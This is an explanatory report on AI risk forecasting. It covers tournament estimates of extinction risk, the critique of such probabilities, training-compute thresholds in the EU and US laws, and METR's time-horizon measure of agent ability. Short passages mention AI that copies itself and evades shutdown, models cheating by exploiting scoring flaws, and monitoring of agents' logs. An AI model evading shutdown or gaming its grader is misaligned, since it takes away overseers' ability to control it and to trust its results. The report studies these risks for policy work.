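The AI experts' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. But both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, where there is evidence going back millions of years, at about 0.004%. They disagreed much more about AI's consequences than about its abilities. The median date for an advanced AI system, which FRI defined by a long list of capabilities, was 2046 among AI experts and 2060 among superforecasters. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2–3%.

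Months of argument did little to close the gap between the superforecasters and the AI experts. From the first stage to the last, the superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the AI experts' fell from 6% to 3%. Karger thought that news about AI safety during the tournament might explain some of the change. About half the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out, so some of the fall may also reflect who stayed. Several participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* blamed the format. One had a dozen teammates, most of them anonymous. He spent about ninety minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning.

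*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests another explanation, that people looked for evidence to confirm their beliefs because nobody would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

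In a later project, FRI tested whether better discussion would narrow the disagreement. It brought together 22 people, some of whom put the risk of AI extinction by 2100 at about 25%, while the sceptics put it at about 0.1%. They spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and, in Karger's view, came to understand one another's arguments well, but they hardly converged. FRI also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might narrow the gap, but the best of them was expected to close it by only about one percentage point. One was whether an independent body such as METR would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Such a finding would raise the sceptics' estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only a 1% chance.

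The two sides agreed more about the long run. The worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction or another disaster that at least halved the population within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when AI would become dangerous.

Experts and superforecasters in the original tournament both said they would put the largest share into AI if they had another $10,000 for reducing existential risk, or the time of 100 new researchers. The superforecasters put nuclear risk first only in the survey after the tournament, and only when allocating $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on preventing catastrophes. A donor deciding where the next grant should go would have got the same answer from either group, so by the value-of-information test, learning which group was right would have had no value to that donor. However,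 people who volunteer for months of debate about extinction are an unusual sample. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had been to an effective altruism meetup.

### How the forecasts of AI progress turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened. Of the four AI questions, three were about language models' scores on standard tests, and the fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

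| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice academic questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated how fast AI would progress, and the superforecasters were further off. Both groups were too optimistic about green energy, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

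Across all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate. Both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of current trends. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the median did not clearly beat the assumption that trends would continue. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which simple rules predict well.

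FRI had hoped that accuracy on near-term questions would show whose estimates of extinction to trust, but it found almost no correlation between accuracy and those estimates. The most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried about the long run than the least accurate. The results so far are therefore almost no help in choosing between 0.38% and 3%. More answers will come in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

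FRI now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys experts and superforecasters about AI's progress, adoption and effects. FRI designed it to reach specialists whom governments would consult but who would not normally use a forecasting site, and to build up a record for each of them. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a survey from April and May, which defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. In 2022 the superforecasters expected advanced AI fourteen years later than the AI experts did, although the people and the definition were different.

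These dates are probably too late. FRI said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Josh Rosenberg, its chief executive, says he has been underwhelmed by how accurately typical experts and superforecasters predict AI capabilities, except in studies of uplift. FRI is using LEAP to identify the most accurate forecasters. Rosenberg also regrets that so few panellists expect the transformative effects that AI companies' leaders talk about, because a small group cannot give that view a fair test against the view that change will be gradual. Someone using the panel's dates could reasonably move them earlier, but that correction is based on benchmark scores and may not apply to forecasts of harm.

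### The case against extinction probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider the 2022 tournament the best exercise of its kind, and use it as their main example of numbers that should not guide policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a government owes people a justification if it limits what they can do, for example by restricting the open release of AI models. They know of three ways a forecaster could supply that justification, and think all three fail for extinction by AI.

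Forecasters can estimate a probability by counting similar past events. For extinction by AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but these provide little evidence about whether superintelligent AI is coming or whether people will lose control of it. Forecasters can also calculate from a theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. The nearest equivalent for AI is a calculation like Cotra's, which depends on much less well-supported assumptions about the brain and does not address loss of control. If neither method works, forecasters have to rely on their own judgement and ask others to trust it because they have been right before.

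Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show how little a forecaster's track record reveals about small risks. One forecaster always gives an event's true probability. The other does the same, except that they never give a figure below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the second forecaster is wrong on only 1% of questions, and then only slightly. If ε is the lowest figure this forecaster will give, the average difference between the two scores is on the order of ε² under the logarithmic rule, which takes the logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened. It is on the order of ε³ under the Brier rule, which uses squared errors. Each forecaster's score on a question has a variance of about 0.1 due to chance. Telling the two apart reliably would therefore take on the order of 1/ε⁴ questions under the logarithmic rule and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier rule.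 With ε at 1%, that is a hundred million and a trillion questions.

These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough with either rule under the same assumptions. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. FRI has been running experiments on low probabilities in which researchers can find out who exaggerates small risks by checking people's answers against known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or bee stings. However, someone who is good at estimating deaths from bee stings may be no better than anyone else at estimating the risk of extinction from AI.

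The most striking evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's side comes from FRI's own survey of the public. Several hundred people first gave a median estimate of 2% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, between the experts' figure and the superforecasters'. FRI then showed them the probabilities of some rare events and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. When FRI took the rarest events off the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained. An FRI employee thought experts and superforecasters would be less easily swayed, but as of 2024 the institute had not tested this.

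Karger accepts that nobody knows how to elicit very low probabilities well. He defends publishing them anyway, because people who debate AI policy already rely on unstated forecasts. Economists have surveyed expectations of inflation since the 1960s, and he wants a similar record for catastrophic risks. He suggests that policymakers run their analysis with probabilities of both 0.3% and 3%. If the best choice is the same, they can go ahead without settling which estimate is right, and if it changes, they should be much less confident. This is good advice, but officials may not handle the numbers so carefully. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist and put the probability that AI would cause human extinction at about 15%.

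Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also narrower than their title suggests, because they accept that such forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. Those would include the foundations that pay for most of this work. They want governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. One reader replied that such policies should also do good if the risk is high, and asked how anyone so uncertain could claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk.

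Narayanan and Kapoor do think governments can use forecasts of AI milestones if the milestones are clearly defined, because forecasters can build a track record on them. The tournament's participants did badly on questions of this kind. That doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, since the errors could be detected only because the questions had answers.

### What the money bought

Marcus Abramovitch, the former top forecaster on Manifold, accepts that early grants for forecasting may have been sensible gambles, but thinks funders have to stop making them if they don't produce results. His estimate of nearly $100 million in funding includes tens of millions for FRI, several million a year for Metaculus, and grants for Manifold, the Swift Centre and Squiggle, a programming language for making estimates. He compares forecasting to blockchain, a tool whose fans went looking for problems it might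 solve. If forecasts were really useful, he argues, more of the money would have gone to teams answering important questions and less to platforms.

Rosenberg disclosed in his reply that he co-founded and runs FRI. He shares many of Abramovitch's concerns, but disputes that the work has changed no decisions. He says most efforts to make forecasts directly useful to decision-makers are only a few years old, and FRI had existed for little more than three years when he replied. Besides advising AI companies and security officials confidentially, FRI has presented its research to the US Congressional Budget Office and the British government's science department, among others. The *International AI Safety Report*, the *AI Index* and reports from RAND cite its work.

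Citations show that people read the research, but not that anyone acted differently. Rosenberg says FRI has shared confidential case studies with its funders and asked them to judge their value, so funders can check claims that outsiders can't. Abramovitch answered that anyone whose job depends on forecasting should assume they overrate it. He notes that he is arguing against his own interest, since he would gain status if people thought forecasting mattered.

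Open Philanthropy's call for better AI benchmarks is the only case that is partly public. According to Rosenberg, the foundation told FRI that the tournament had played a role in the call's launch and design. The link makes sense, since a funder who believed the tournament's forecasts about benchmarks had good reason to pay for harder ones. Models improved faster than the forecasters expected, which strengthened the case for harder benchmarks. But the tournament was only part of the inspiration, and a funder watching scores rise in 2023 might have issued the same call without it. The call could reduce risk only if someone used the new benchmarks to make a safer decision.

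Another commenter noticed that Rosenberg's reply had little content apart from its AI examples, and argued that forecasting should therefore have to compete for funding with the rest of AI safety, which is a higher standard. Rosenberg mostly agreed, and said that measuring AI deserved a place in that budget alongside governance and technical research. The commenter also pointed out that influence isn't necessarily good. Rosenberg had mentioned AI 2027's effect on public debate, for instance, without showing that the effect was beneficial.

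A researcher who works on the Social Science Prediction Platform, another forecasting project, suggested making the argument more concrete. She could think of organisations and governments interested in forecasts that together spend over $100 billion a year, though she expected most of them to do nothing substantive with what they learned. For each one, someone could record what share of its spending was informed by forecasts and how much the forecasts changed that spending. Nobody has published such a tally, which would be better evidence than citations or the number of meetings with officials.

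Accurate forecasts can still go unused. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about research on the US intelligence agencies, which tried crowd forecasting and found it accurate but did not build the predictions into their internal reports. Analysts had little reason to take part, since a bad forecast could embarrass them and a good one might be forgotten. Decision-makers also wanted explanations and were not ready to act on a number from a group they didn't know.

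### Forecasts about safeguards

Officials choosing a safeguard need to know how much it would reduce the risk, which they cannot learn from a probability of doom alone. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay illustrated the problem with an asteroid. If everyone were sure that governments would divert any asteroid heading for Earth, the forecast risk of extinction from asteroids would be close to zero. Governments would still need to divert them, because the forecast is low only if they do. Forecasts of extinction by AI depend on similar assumptions about what companies and governments will do, and forecasters usually leave those assumptions unstated.

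A conditional policy forecast gives the risk with and without a safeguard. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12% and thinks a safeguard would cut it to 10.8%. Another puts the chance at 2% and thinks the same safeguard would cut it to 1%. Their estimates of the danger differ by a factor of six, but their estimates of the benefit are close, at 1.2 and 1 percentage points. If the safeguard is worth adopting whenever it cuts the risk by at least half a percentage point, both should support it. A third forecaster who also starts at 12% but thinks the safeguard is useless should oppose it.

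The 2022 tournament did not ask questions of this kind. In a survey afterwards, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100, assuming AGI arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. These answers show how much each group's estimate depends on timelines, but they do not help anyone choose a safeguard.

Even a question about a safeguard can mislead if it is badly worded. Suppose the safeguard always halves the risk, from 2% to 1% in calm times and from 10% to 5% after a frightening incident, and that governments would impose it only after an incident. A perfect forecaster would then put the risk at 5% if governments adopt the safeguard and 2% if they don't, so the safeguard would seem to more than double the risk. Researchers have to ask forecasters what would happen if governments imposed the safeguard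 and everything else at the time were the same.

Rosenberg says that, in his experience, causal forecasts are often the most useful to decision-makers. An example is an estimate of how much various safeguards would reduce AI-enabled cyber risk. Governments considering whether to make companies screen orders for synthetic DNA need the same kind of estimate. Rosenberg says prediction markets have no good way of collecting these forecasts and discourage traders from explaining their reasoning. FRI instead pays experts and superforecasters to answer directly. Their forecasts are hard to score, because nobody observes what would have happened if a government had made the opposite choice about a safeguard. Rosenberg admits that fitting the forecasts to decision-makers' needs is still a big challenge.

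Cost is another obstacle, because each safeguard and each combination of safeguards needs its own forecasts. Rosenberg expects AI to make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper and faster. The trend on ForecastBench, FRI's test of AI forecasting, suggested that AI systems could match the best human forecasters within about a year. Officials could then ask AI systems about the exact policy they are considering and supply confidential documents they could never share with a public forecasting site.

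## Training-compute trends and the thresholds in law

Several major AI laws refer to training compute, but none refers to a timeline or a probability of extinction. The EU's AI Act places extra safety duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and laws in California and New York use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Researchers were measuring and extrapolating training compute before legislators took an interest in it, so if research on AI progress has affected any binding rules, it has probably affected these thresholds.

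### Estimating compute and its growth

Most developers don't publish a model's training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describe two methods. One starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second of each chip × seconds of training × share of the peak achieved

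The last term is usually between 20% and 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The other method starts from the model. For each token (a word or part of one) in the training data, each active parameter needs about two operations to process it and four more to learn from it:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B to try both formulas. The second gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens. A more detailed count comes to 4.06 × 10²⁵. Meta trained the model on 16,384 chips, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that peak, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 67 days, which is within the two to four months that large runs usually last.

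If a company publishes neither set of details, Epoch AI, a non-profit that collects data on AI progress, often estimates its models' training compute from benchmark scores. For models with known compute, these estimates are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough to plot a trend over ten years, but not always to apply a legal threshold. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gives 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the EU's threshold, but the true figure is 7.9 × 10²⁴.

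*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) fitted growth rates to estimates of this kind. It found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and has doubled about every six months, or grown fourfold each year, since the early 2010s. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* repeated the analysis with three times as many estimates, up to May 2024, and found growth of 4.1 times a year (90% interval 3.7 to 4.6). Growth among the ten largest models at any time slowed around 2018 to about 4.2 times a year, or 3.3 if two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, are included.

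Epoch then checked whether growth of four to five times a year would have predicted later models. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020. Fourfold annual growth from there gives 10²⁵ by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵. However, Epoch derived the growth rate partly from the models it was supposed to predict, which weakens the test. Someone with only data from before GPT-3 would have found growth of three to seven times a year, depending on which models they counted.

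A forecast made in advance was also fairly accurate. Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* projected that the largest models would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 if fourfold growth continued. The first model that Epoch believes passed that level, xAI's Grok-3, came out in February 2025. In July 2026, Epoch still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run, though companies may have run larger ones without disclosing them.

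### Where the legal numbers came from

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 was the first major rule to use a compute threshold. It also set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

| Rule | Main line (FLOP) | What developers above it must do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10²⁶ | Report training plans and safety test results to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
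| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Report critical safety incidents and, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million, publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar to California | Takes effect January 2027 |

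Nobody has shown that trend research determined any of these thresholds. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, but does not explain how legislators chose that figure. The European Commission says only that the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models. Lennart Heim and Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, who both worked on the 2022 paper about compute trends, also co-wrote the Joint Research Centre's study. Even they say only that legislators "likely" set the threshold to match the leading models of the time.

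The compute figures are consistent with that explanation. When negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, GPT-4's training compute was about twice the Act's threshold and Gemini Ultra's, at Google, was about five times the threshold, by Epoch's estimates. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's compute, so anyone who wanted to set a threshold just below it needed an outside estimate, though not necessarily Epoch's. The American threshold of 10²⁶ was about five times GPT-4's compute, or roughly a year's growth ahead of it. This also suggests that officials knew the trend, but that is an inference from the numbers.

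Later events are better documented. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Joint Research Centre assembled 15 outside experts, whose work produced the compute study and five others. The Joint Research Centre (2025) says this work informed the Commission's guidelines for developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission (2025) issued those guidelines in July, with an annex on training compute. Epoch AI (2026) also reports paid consultations with the EU AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. So researchers who study compute trends helped officials apply the threshold, although the public record doesn't show which parts of the guidelines would have been different without their help.

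Researchers have had less visible success in changing the threshold itself. Erben and colleagues advised raising it to 10²⁶ and reviewing it twice a year. By then, France and Germany were already pushing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal Commission note from early 2026 that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change. If the Commission raises the threshold, it will be hard to separate the effect of the research from that of two large governments that wanted the same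 change for industrial reasons.

### How many models cross the lines

The case for raising the line rests mainly on forecasts of how many models will exceed it.

| Forecast | Line (FLOP) | Date | Number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erben and colleagues | 10²⁵ | August 2025 to August 2026 | 25 to 2,007 |
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | 10²⁵ | End of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | 10²⁶ | End of 2028 | 45 to 148 |
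| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ | Start of 2027 | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ | 2030 | 235 (61 to 528) |

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects the world's total stock of AI compute and divides it among models of different sizes, following the pattern of past years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts only notable models, and the figures in brackets come from its scenarios for weak and strong investment. The first range in the table is too wide to be useful for deciding how many evaluators to hire. But the forecasts agree that the numbers will rise quickly, so a regulator with a fixed threshold has to raise it from time to time or examine many more models.

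By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 public models above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that might be. The 33 included the leading models of the time, but also Inflection-2, a chatbot model from 2023, and three video generators. Epoch gave numerical estimates for 25 of the 33, and only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 were above 10²⁶. A threshold of 10²⁶ would therefore have excluded many models that hardly anyone considered dangerous, but also every OpenAI and Google model with a numerical estimate. The advice looks better for later and larger models, but on Epoch's median forecast, about 30 models will exceed the higher threshold by the start of 2027. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, which would provide an official count.

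### A fixed line and falling requirements

Counting models does not settle where the line should be, because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute a language model needs for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a fall of almost threefold a year. Suppose some dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. If the requirement falls threefold a year, three years later it is

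10²⁵ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP

A thousand of the chips that Meta used, running at 40% of their peak, would take about 290 days for the first run and 11 days for the second. The second model would be far below the EU's threshold, so its developer would have no duty to notify anyone on the basis of compute. Even at the slow end of Ho's range, with a halving every 14 months, the requirement would fall to 1.7 × 10²⁴. These rates are uncertain because measuring efficiency directly at the largest scales is prohibitively expensive and breakthroughs tend to come suddenly.

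To keep covering the same capability, legislators would have to lower the threshold to 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch counted at least 324 models above 10²³ FLOP by May 2025, so a threshold that low would cover many harmless models. Erben and colleagues conclude that regulators should use compute only to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which means raising the threshold as the largest training runs grow. They add that society may have adapted to an old capability by the time it becomes cheap. That may be true of persuasive text, for example, but it is much less reassuring for help with making a pathogen, because defences could take longer than three years to build.

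Developers can also improve a model with very little extra training. In an example from Erben and colleagues, a step that trained Tülu 405B to prefer useful answers took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute already used, and raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. That gain was small, but similar steps can improve a specific skill much more. Models such as OpenAI's o1 also give better answers when they compute for longer during use, and a threshold for training compute does not include that extra compute. A developer who trained a small model on a large model's answers would not have to count the compute that went into the large one either, at least under the rules that Erben and colleagues propose.

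They warn that compute thresholds would stop working altogether if companies reused old base models and improved them with little extra compute. In 2025 they saw no sign of this, but Epoch found that year that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had concentrated on the later stages of training. Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If that is right, GPT-5, the newer and more capable model, would be below the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. However, the GPT-4.5 estimate is based on benchmark scores and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

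*AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, objects that a single compute threshold ties a law that should be technology-neutral to one way of building AI. Defenders mostly concede that compute is a crude measure. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says that laws use it mainly because it easily identifies potentially dangerous systems in advance. Erben and colleagues think developers usually know one to three weeks before the main training run that a model will exceed the threshold, while testing for dangerous capabilities has to wait until there is a model to test. Heim and Koessler (2024), in an earlier paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, treat compute as an initial filter to be followed by closer examination.

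The EU has procedures for correcting the compute threshold's mistakes in both directions. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold for other reasons, which it says can include the model's autonomy and use of tools. These procedures work much better for false alarms than for missed models. A company has a strong incentive to contest a designation it thinks is mistaken, but nobody has to tell the AI Office that a model below the threshold has become dangerous. The office has to find that out for itself, without the threshold flagging the model for review.

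### What happens above the line

A threshold only determines who has to report, so any reduction in risk has to come from the duties attached to it. In the EU, developers must also evaluate their models and reduce the systemic risks they find. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand access to a model, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The EU postponed other parts of the Act in July but not these (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). If the AI Office makes a company fix a dangerous model before release, the rules will have reduced catastrophic risk, but it has had the power to do so for only about two months, which is too short a time to judge.

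Enforcement also depends on developers reporting their training compute honestly. The AI Office can ask a developer for two estimates of it, one based on hardware and one based on parameters, and Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold between them as evidence of a breach. A company that falsified both consistently would pass this test. Cloud providers could supply independent records, but about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need help from other governments to get many of those records.

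Trend research can help the AI Office use its staff well. If the office can properly examine 15 models a year but the compute threshold covers 50, a better threshold or a better ranking of those models will direct evaluators to the ones that matter most. The benefit is limited because it depends on the evaluations finding dangers that the developer missed or ignored.

A better compute threshold would do less to improve California's law. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and lets the state seek penalties if they break them, but it leaves the choice of safeguards to the companies. A company with a weak framework can therefore comply fully and be no safer, whether the threshold is 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations.

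## METR's time horizon as a measure of approaching danger

A regulator can use training compute to measure how much went into a model, but not what the model can do. METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because scores on existing tests were hard to relate to what a model might do in the world. Models that scored well still could not reliably do the work of a remote assistant. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests this is because AI agents (models that use tools and act over many steps) often have the skill for each step but struggle to string the steps together. If so, the length of the tasks they can finish is a good summary of their abilities.

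### From human hours to a horizon

To measure how long tasks take people, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of them as fast as they can, with broadly the same instructions and tools as the AI, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. METR then runs each model six times on every task and scores the runs automatically. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

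The last step is to fit a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ h)^b)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because a task of exactly that length gives a success probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%. The exponent b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's first estimates for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. These two points imply that b is about 0.58, which fixes the rest of the curve:

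| Chance of success | Task length |
|---|---|
| 99% | 7 seconds |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 43% | 8 hours |
| 22% | 40 hours |

The first and last rows extrapolate the curve a long way and are only illustrative, but the curve is clearly shallow. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% cuts the horizon by a factor of almost eleven, while doubling a task's length lowers the success rate by only about ten percentage points. Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), explored a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work. The 80% horizon would then be about a third of the 50% horizon. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was less than a tenth of its 50% horizon, so it was probably failing some short tasks for reasons other than their length.

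The time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

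### The results so far

The first five rows below come from METR's January update, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Lee (2026) reported the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 in April, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | METR's confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
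| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

In May METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

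METR has revised its figures twice in 2026. In January it enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. This made progress look faster, cutting the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131 and the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, although METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models. METR accepts that it has no strict rule for choosing tasks and that the new ones probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Much of the apparent acceleration since 2023 therefore depends on which tasks METR added.

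The second revision, made in March, corrected a statistical mistake. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. The January figures in the table predate the correction.

The trend has held up better than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data in November to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons rose by 28–47% when the analysis accounted for people who tried a task and failed, whom METR's averages leave out. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

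An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor changes the date when AI reaches a given level, but not the doubling time. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which take three and a half months at the fast rate and more than eight months at the slow one. If METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, the error would change the doubling time as well, but ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data.

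### Twelve hours to a working month

A planner might ask when AI will be able to do a month of skilled work, about 167 hours. Getting there from Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours takes log₂(167 ÷ 12) ≈ 3.8 doublings. The table gives the number of months from February 2026, when Anthropic released the model, and repeats the calculation for both ends of METR's confidence interval. Press accounts of METR's latest chart give the middle doubling time, four months.

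| Horizon in February 2026 | Doublings needed | 89 days each | Four months each | Seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 5.1 | 15 months | 20 months | 35 months |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | 11 months | 15 months | 27 months |
| 66 hours | 1.3 | 4 months | 5 months | 9 months |

The central estimate is January 2027 at the fast rate and spring 2028 at the slow one. METR's original paper, which used the slow rate and started from weaker models, projected that AI would automate many month-long software tasks by 2030. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends the trend to tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours. It describes its dates as an extrapolation rather than a forecast of when AI will replace products. Its error bands account for the choice of models but not for METR's choice of tasks.

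A company expecting month-long autonomy by January 2027 has to rely on safeguards that already exist. It can restrict which systems its agents may enter, require a person to approve risky actions and assign more staff to read the agents' logs. If it had until spring 2028, it could also develop and test better automated monitoring, and a funder could start a two-year research programme in February 2026 and use the results. A law that moved at the pace of the EU's AI Act would come too late for either date, since the Act took 32 months to get from political agreement to enforceable duties for general-purpose models. The difference between the two rates therefore matters most for projects of one to two years, while restricting agents' access is worth doing under either rate.

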